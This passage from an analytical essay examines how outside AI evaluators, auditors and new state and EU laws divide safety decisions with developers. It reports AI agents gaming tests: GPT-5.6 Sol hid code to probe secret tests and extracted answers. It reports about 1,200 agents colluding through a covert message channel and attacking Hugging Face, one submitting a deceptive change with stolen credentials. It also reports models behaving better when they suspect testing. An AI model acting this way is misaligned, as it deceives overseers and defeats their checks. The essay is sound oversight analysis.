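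The foundation has no example of a model with such a loyalty, or of CAISI refusing to look for one. It also overstates its case by saying that the government's evaluations are classified, since CAISI publishes some of them. But the Action Plan fits the foundation's argument well. It ordered a test for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but its passage on bias ordered no matching test for the American government's. It also called for federal agencies to buy only models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", which leaves the executive branch to judge whether a model's view of the executive branch is objective.

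Careful, neutral staff can't correct this, because the gap lies in the questions they receive. Unlike the advisers in the incentive models, an evaluator here could share the client's goals, report every result honestly and still leave the public uninformed. An evaluator under Congress would also answer to politicians, but to different ones, and in Krishna and Morgan's model the second expert was useful because the two experts had opposed interests.

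The worry would be fairly easy to test, because CAISI already has a method for counting how often a model repeats a government's misleading claims. It could write a second set of questions about claims by American administrations of both parties and ask the same models.

### A report that recommends nothing

The International AI Safety Report tries to avoid these problems by working for many governments under a mandate that excludes policy recommendations. It summarises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, much as the IPCC does for climate change. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

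The mandate removes one kind of value judgement, since the experts don't say whether a country should license models or how much growth it should give up for safety. They still have to decide which risks deserve a chapter and how to describe weak evidence.

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much the choice of summary can matter. A summary could say that language models gave beginners no significant help with the main outcome, or that they probably helped a little on a typical task. Both are accurate and neither recommends anything, but a minister who reads only the first will probably do nothing, while one who reads only the second may order more tests. Including both would solve the problem in this case, but a report on the whole field can't include every reading of every study.

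The report's choice of risks has already helped set a government's testing programme. In *Early lessons*, the British institute's staff say that the report's 2024 interim edition helped them decide which risks to treat as critical. The report made no recommendations, but a danger that its writers left out would have been less likely to be among them.

Ministers also use the report. When Kyle explained the institute's new name to Parliament, he cited the 2025 edition on the possibility of risks from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them, and said the government could not ignore such risks. The experts had described a danger and the minister decided that it mattered, which is how the neutral adviser rule is supposed to work. He didn't mention any danger in the report that he had decided to ignore, and Parliament couldn't have known whether there was one without reading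 the report.

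## AI evaluators who work with developers

An AI company can usually tell an evaluator what it wants more precisely than a minister can. Many developers publish policies that name the abilities they consider dangerous and the level at which they will act, so an evaluator shouldn't have to guess what worries the client. The neutral adviser rule should therefore be more likely to work here than elsewhere in AI.

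METR, a nonprofit, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. It studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR sets a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and records how often it finishes each one. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results, roughly

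p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person would need for the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. It isn't a measure of how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with an 11-hour horizon might finish in minutes a task that takes a person 11 hours.

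In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to learn about the secret tests its answer had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR published results for three ways of scoring these runs.

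| How METR scores a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task can the model do within the rules? |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How does the model do when it doesn't cheat? |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given | How long a task can the model get a pass on, by any method? |

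The first row suits a company that wants honest work from the model. The third is more relevant to someone who worries that the model will get around people's checks, although stealing the answer to a task doesn't show that the model could have done the work. The second row is a weaker compromise than it sounds, because leaving out the cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

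By publishing all three estimates, METR gave conditional advice. The horizon is about 11 hours if an answer obtained by cheating counts as a failure, and far longer if it doesn't. A reader who distrusts METR's standard method can use another estimate. The 11.3-hour figure also assumes that METR caught all the cheating, because any run it missed would have counted as a success and raised the estimate.

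METR then said that none of the three was a robust measurement. But OpenAI's safety policy sets a yes-or-no question, whether a model has reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, and METR answered that it didn't believe this one had. It based that answer on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The answer may well have been right, but it wasn't conditional, and METR attached no probability to it. A reader who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm can't tell from it whether to be reassured.

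### Who sets the levels

METR helped to invent the policies it now tests models against. METR's *Updates* lists a description of "responsible scaling policies" that METR published in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Under such a policy, a developer measures dangerous abilities as its models improve and plans stronger safeguards for when a model reaches a certain level. According to METR's *Careers*, most major developers have since adopted this approach. METR's *Featured Research* includes an analysis of twelve such policies and says that METR has advised developers on them.

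So an outside adviser helped to design the form, and each company filled in the levels. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its members' own teams check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and then whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders may check this work, test the company's claims with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The forum says they "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. None of these jobs includes choosing the threshold, and the company decides whether to bring in outsiders.

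OpenAI writes its own Critical levels. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against the one for self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI itself announced in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is a sustained doubling of the speed of its research. In August 2026 the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Someone still has to specify what "twice as fast" means. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. A project then takes 55% of the time it used to (0.5 + 0.5 / 10), which makes research about 1.8 times as fast, just under the threshold. But if the researchers also use AI to run experiments they would never have attempted otherwise,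 the value of their work might have more than doubled. When METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, though METR doubts that the true effect is that large.

Outside advisers can be very useful when they criticise how a company measures itself against the level it has set. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such things. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This last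 objection goes beyond the test because it concerns which danger Anthropic should watch for, and Anthropic was free to ignore it.

On the public record, outside advisers helped create this kind of policy and they criticise the tests, but companies set the levels. METR's private advice may have changed some of those levels.

This division of labour follows the neutral adviser rule but loses most of the rule's democratic justification, because an AI company represents its owners, not the public. An evaluator who faithfully applies the company's level keeps her own values out of the result, but the result doesn't reflect the public's values either.

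METR is open about its own aims. It warns on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. In its March 2025 advice on the White House's AI Action Plan, METR recommended that the government prepare to require external oversight of the largest AI projects if circumstances called for it. This is open issue advocacy in Pielke's sense, and it helps readers allow for METR's leanings when interpreting its results. However, METR's concern with loss of control influences what it looks for, and a company that asked it only about control could learn little about discrimination or fraud.

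### Money and access

METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Foundations and individual donors provide most of its money. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months. Governments also contribute. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove.

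AI companies do give METR free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in its largest investigation, but that is small compared with $71 million. The developers' permission matters much more. METR did 12 of the 15 model evaluations it lists in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can test an OpenAI model that is already on sale without the company's goodwill, but needs it to test a model before release or to read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

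Companies also need to trust that METR won't leak what it learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This probably makes companies more willing to share, but it means fewer colleagues can catch a mistake.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research, a company that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It turns down work if the fee depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but like the auditors in Gujarat, Apollo still has a reason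 to please whoever decides on the next contract. METR avoids this financial incentive by refusing fees, but it still has a reason to please the developers who give it access.

The terms under which METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol show how much power a company can have over an unpaid evaluator. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of their review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms the previous November.

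### A report that companies could leave quietly

METR negotiated better terms for a broader study. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents inside their own companies, and whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

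The four companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also leave the study without the public finding out.

That option weakens one of the best arguments for outside advice. A regulator can treat an adviser's silence as bad news only if it knows there is a result to hide. All four companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and then left.

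METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and how hard it fought over removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Many careful writers would drop such claims anyway, but a buyer choosing between two companies' models would have liked the comparisons.

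### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break into software. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

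Some of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for information about how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, in order to fool it.

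OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. Six were similar to questions in METR's own proposal for investigating such incidents, published the day before the agreement. They included what the agents did, why, and whether they hid it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the bad behaviour. It was a reasonable question, given the impossible tasks, though a "yes" would also shift some responsibility away from OpenAI's model.

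Three questions from METR's proposal were left out:

- Was the incident part of a wider pattern?
- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could OpenAI fix it?

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, so the remaining questions were mostly about the agents rather than the company. The British survey suggested that clients influence reports most by helping to set the questions. The findings in this case were still embarrassing, but the investigators could not examine whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

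OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators and at first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators complained about the gaps this left, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then revised the report substantially.

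The investigators still couldn't read all the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read for them, the same model that some of the agents in the incident had been running on. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent description, and the copy of Sol that analysed this failed to make clear that the proposal was deceptive. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI had let outsiders apply their own methods, as its policy promises, but because their visits were short, one of OpenAI's own products did much of the analysis.

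OpenAI could remove any private information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator who is thinking about future invitations may soften a report even if the client never asks for it.

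The incident also made one of METR's earlier judgements look too generous. In its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI to explain how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. He also asked whether the company had restricted any information for the METR and Redwood investigation (Blumenthal, 2026).

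METR wanted more access than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the internal model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

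### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo argues for more access because AI models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them and may behave better as a result. An evaluator who can only send questions and read the answers might pass a model that would misbehave in ordinary use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought as it worked. Removing passages in which it reasoned that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert bad actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Under a developer's hypothetical limit of 20%, this model could pass or fail depending on whether it suspected a test.

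Reading the chain of thought doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in words. An outside evaluator who could read only the model's words would have missed most of this awareness.

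Apollo asks for access to raw chains of thought, to versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and to the model's internal activity as it produces an answer. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to train the model further and to use any method the company has for making the model less aware of being tested. In general, Apollo thinks outsiders should get the same access as a company's own testers unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

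Apollo would benefit from this because it does this kind of testing professionally, but the experiment with o3 is good evidence that the problem is real. The request also exposes a gap in the neutral adviser rule. The rule lets the adviser choose the methods, but a developer decides which methods are possible when it decides what to share. A company could let an evaluator choose any test she likes from those possible and still rule out every test likely to find deception. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, and Apollo suggests that evaluators could do the most sensitive work in isolated environments.

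### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to match the commitment.

OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators in November. Its terms with Apollo protect unfavourable findings and are better than those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR has published more work from inside OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee reported finding several new weaknesses during three weeks of trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and its website lists an independent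 assessment of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic by October.

It is hard to say how much of this the pledges caused. A METR employee had already spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems in a study published in March, and METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. But outside scrutiny still depended on someone choosing to ask for it. In August, Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that could request an outside review of the latest risk report, had not requested one.

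Embedding evaluators should help most with time and access. An evaluator who is there when a company plans its tests can object before anyone runs them, unlike Aghion and Tirole's thesis jurors, who arrive too late. But an evaluator who works beside a company's staff for months may come to share their view of what is normal, which would be a form of allegiance effect. Nobody has tested whether this happens to embedded AI evaluators. Companies could help find out by asking outside evaluators to judge some of the same evidence.

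### Whether evaluators make developers look safer than they are

A company that gives outside evaluators access gets favourable publicity, even if it chose the questions and the thresholds. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that OpenAI could now advertise an independent investigation without submitting to one. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms. Another comment, under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report, said that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

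Some critics think this approach puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. If a company may release a model unless an outsider finds something wrong, weak tests and short visits favour the company. A stricter system would make the company prove that the model is safe. Evaluators can't supply that proof, as the British institute admits, so a reassuring report could make the public less worried than it ought to be. Evaluation may also attract people and money that would otherwise go into campaigning for laws.

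METR's main answer is that it has never claimed to provide oversight. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with companies as informal pilots and said it didn't yet have the formal arrangements it thought evaluators should have. METR calls the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation a useful step because both sides could try out the work without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. This is a fair defence of METR's honesty, but it is less convincing about the effect on the public, since far more people will hear that a model had an "independent evaluation" than will read the note explaining what that means.

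Evaluators can also cite what they have published as evidence of independence. METR reported that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, that OpenAI's new model cheated more than any other public model it had tested that way, and that both companies' monitoring systems had weaknesses. An organisation that existed to flatter developers would have withheld these findings. The critics have a stronger argument about thresholds, because better measurement can't help if a company has set them at the wrong level.

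It is harder to judge whether evaluation delays stricter laws. Evaluators give legislators methods and trained people to build on, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate about the Hugging Face incident in September. But voluntary access may persuade some legislators that they needn't act. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, however, saw the incident as a reason for legislators to act. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent, so they want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and then bring in outside experts such as METR.

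## Laws that give ends to governments and methods to outside bodies

The European Union began giving outside evaluators a legal role in 2024, and two American states passed laws that do so in 2026. A statute must either assign a decision to someone or leave it open, so these laws show how legislators think ends and methods should be divided.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation with the same division between ends and methods. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which could be businesses or nonprofits, that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of them. The government would check the regulators' results and could revoke their licences.

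### Regulators that compete for customers

Public agencies write rules slowly and struggle to hire AI specialists. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to develop better tools because they would compete for customers. All of these regulators must meet the government's outcomes to keep their licences, so they aren't supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) contrasts this with performance-based regulation, in which the government also sets the goal but the regulated company works out how to reach it. In a regulatory market, a private regulator independent of the company is supposed to work out the method.

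This arrangement applies the neutral adviser rule to licensed private regulators, and it has the same weakness. *Regulatory Markets* describes outcomes as "metrics or principles". A government that sets a metric has to do the difficult work of specifying it, but if it sets only a principle, such as "acceptable risk", the private regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

For rare disasters, the government also can't tell from results whether a regulator is doing its job. Suppose each model must have no more than a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If ten models run for ten years at that limit, there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe (0.999¹⁰⁰). If a regulator allows ten times the risk, the chance is still 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a clean record would be weak evidence that the regulator is doing its job. The government would have to judge regulators by the tests they run beforehand,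 and someone would have to decide which tests are acceptable.

Competition could also favour lenient regulators. Three honest regulators might each have a 20% chance of passing a particular dangerous model by mistake. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can find out in advance which one would pass it, the model has about a 49% chance of getting through (1 − 0.8³).

*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a formal model to study how a government should pay private regulators. If it rewards them only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators have little reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends paying them by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have caught. The government would then have to check the regulators' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

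Staffing is another problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which makes a similar proposal, predicts that private regulators will recruit from AI companies, so some staff may own shares in the companies they regulate. It suggests requiring staff to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

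### Four drafts of a California law

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, began as something close to a regulatory market. Its successive drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), changed who would decide what level of risk was acceptable.

| Version | Who would decide how much risk is acceptable | What a developer would gain from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A private certifier, under a plan accepted by the Attorney General | Immunity from lawsuits over harm the model caused |
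| Later 2025 draft | A private certifier, under minimum requirements from the Attorney General | A presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care |
| June 2026 | A state commission | A way to show that its model exceeded the legal minimum |
| September 2026, as enacted | Nobody named | An audit that a court may consider but needn't accept |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the immunity in the bill's first version, which would have given private certifiers great power. Someone injured by a model that met the certifiers' idea of "acceptable mitigation of risk" could have had no claim against its developer.

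The June 2026 draft came closest to the neutral adviser rule. A seven-member commission would have written the safety standards. Its members would have included people from AI companies, a researcher, a workers' representative and the Attorney General. The standards had to cover whether a model's level of risk was "appropriate", given its purpose, the people affected, and how severe and likely the harms were. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, supported the bill because the state would set the outcomes and independent experts would verify them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of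 specialists.

Legislators then removed the commission, and with it the requirement to judge whether a level of risk was appropriate. The governor signed the amended bill on 9 September. Omidyar's description therefore fits the draft better than the law.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations". It defines them partly by their skill in "identifying the metrics and methodologies" on which an assessment is based, so their job includes specifying what to measure and how. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The state's Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies, using criteria it must develop by January 2028. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. It could use this process to gain considerable control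 over the metrics, but the law doesn't require it to set a pass mark.

The verifiers have a lot of freedom, but they have little power because no developer has to hire one. McNerney's press release calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney). A developer that does hire a verifier may pay the market rate as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, which is already Apollo's policy.

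### Who may call themselves an auditor

California enacted AB 1405 on the same day. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with the state's AI laws. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires them to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones are available. The Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards. If that is still true in 2029, the auditors will have to make many of these choices themselves.

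The law is more precise about independence. An auditor can't audit anything that it materially designed for the same client, so an adviser who wrote a developer's risk controls couldn't later be paid to approve them. The law doesn't specify who should write those controls. Auditors must also report any material gaps in their access. If the Hugging Face investigation had been an audit under this law, that requirement would have covered the unread transcripts.

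An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the developer days after signing the report, which is a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

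Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. The law requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The requirement starts in 2028 or within 90 days of a developer first qualifying, whichever is later.

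LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) explains that each developer must write and publish its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for these frameworks (Wilson Sonsini), a narrower matter than whether the model is safe. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls.

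Suppose two developers use the same test of how much a model raises beginners' success rate at a dangerous task. The first promises extra safeguards if the rise reaches 20 percentage points, and the second if it reaches 10. The first then releases a model that scores 15 and the second releases one that scores 12, both without the extra safeguards. An auditor would find that only the second developer had broken its promise, although its model is less dangerous. Unless the state can show that the first developer's framework is too weak to satisfy the law, cautious developers have a reason to promise less.

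A loose framework also has a drawback, because anyone can read it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must publish a redacted version of the audit report and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law.

The table compares the decisions in the three state laws.

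| Decision | SB 813 | AB 1405 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers count | Verifier | Legislature, in whichever law the audit covers | Legislature, which names catastrophic risks |
| The comparison, test and score | Verifier proposes, agency reviews | Depends on the law the audit covers | Developer |
| The threshold | Nobody named | Depends on the law the audit covers | Developer |
| How to carry out the check | Verifier proposes, agency reviews | Auditor, following industry standards where they exist | Auditor, following "generally accepted auditing standards" |
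| Which outsider to hire | Whoever commissions the work, usually the developer | Whoever commissions the work, usually the developer | Developer |

The Illinois auditor probably has the best chance of staying neutral, because the question is about as constrained as Pielke would want. The question can be this constrained only because the company has already chosen how much risk to accept. A verifier in California has more room to challenge a company's view of risk, so her own values can affect the result more.

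A federal draft bill from two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have federally licensed verifiers judge twice a year whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. Judging adequacy requires some idea of how much risk is tolerable, so the verifiers would need either a standard from the government or one of their own. The bill could directly affect Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state will accept compliance with federal rules that its emergency management agency finds at least equivalent to the state's own.

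In June 2026 Anthropic proposed something in between, with evaluators publishing whether they disagree with a developer's estimate of its models' risks. An evaluator could do that in Jeffrey's way, by reporting only probabilities. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer.

### From a European right to a number

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds another body between the legislature and the developer. The Act treats software that selects job applicants as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, developers must test the software against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The Act doesn't specify the metrics or thresholds.

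Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to fill in the details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested the standards. Companies don't have to follow them, but if the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it has met the requirements it covers.

Discrimination shows how much a committee might decide. Suppose a hiring tool assesses two groups of applicants.

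| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 45 | 18 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 | 8 |
| All applicants selected | 50 | 26 |

In both groups, the tool selects 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. If the standard measures bias by comparing error rates, the tool is unbiased. If it compares the share of applicants selected, the tool looks biased, because group B's rate is 52% of group A's, below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. The right measure depends partly on why fewer people in group B are qualified and on the political question of whether employers should do anything about it. If the committee picks a measure but doesn't set the largest acceptable gap, the developer will have to set it.

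The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. Companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, while groups that represent consumers or minorities often can't. Members of the European Parliament cannot vote on the resulting standards.

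The case for delegation is still fairly strong. Parliament couldn't write a test for every kind of high-risk software, and engineers can revise a standard more easily than legislators can amend a law. The Commission can also refuse to list a bad standard, or write its own specifications if the standards bodies are late or neglect fundamental rights. Speed has been the weakest argument so far, because the standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. Review by the Commission is a real safeguard, but it depends on officials noticing that choosing error rates over selection rates is a decision about equality. If they approve the standard without noticing, the committee will in effect have made that decision, even though the Commission has the formal authority.

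For general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, the EU used a code of practice instead. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and published the code in July 2025 after taking comments from more than a thousand participants. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code lists four that signatories must always consider: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation. Its safety chapter calls for each company to define measurable levels of risk and justify which it considers acceptable.

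The experts thus had a large say in which dangers count, but companies set the first version of the threshold, much as in Illinois. In the EU, however, a company has to defend its choice to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge it. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign.

### The auditor in the White House accord

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 settles much less. It promises "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't specify who picks that person or what standard applies. No law backs the promise, so the company presumably decides both, as OpenAI did when it chose its embedded evaluators.

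The word "or" matters because it lets a company keep its promise by hiring either an auditor or an evaluator. An auditor in the Illinois sense checks whether a company has kept to a standard, while an evaluator may form her own view of the danger. The company could hire an auditor to confirm that it follows a policy it wrote itself, or it could do much better by letting an evaluator choose the tests and publish whatever she finds.

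The statutes are firmer, but they establish only who has the right to decide. The text of SB 813 doesn't show whether the agency will question the metrics that verifiers propose or approve them all. Researchers can find out once the agency starts designating verifiers, especially if two of them test the same model and disagree. In Illinois, the first audits come in 2028, but developers already publish safety frameworks, so anyone can compare the versions from before and after the law to see whether companies have started to promise less.
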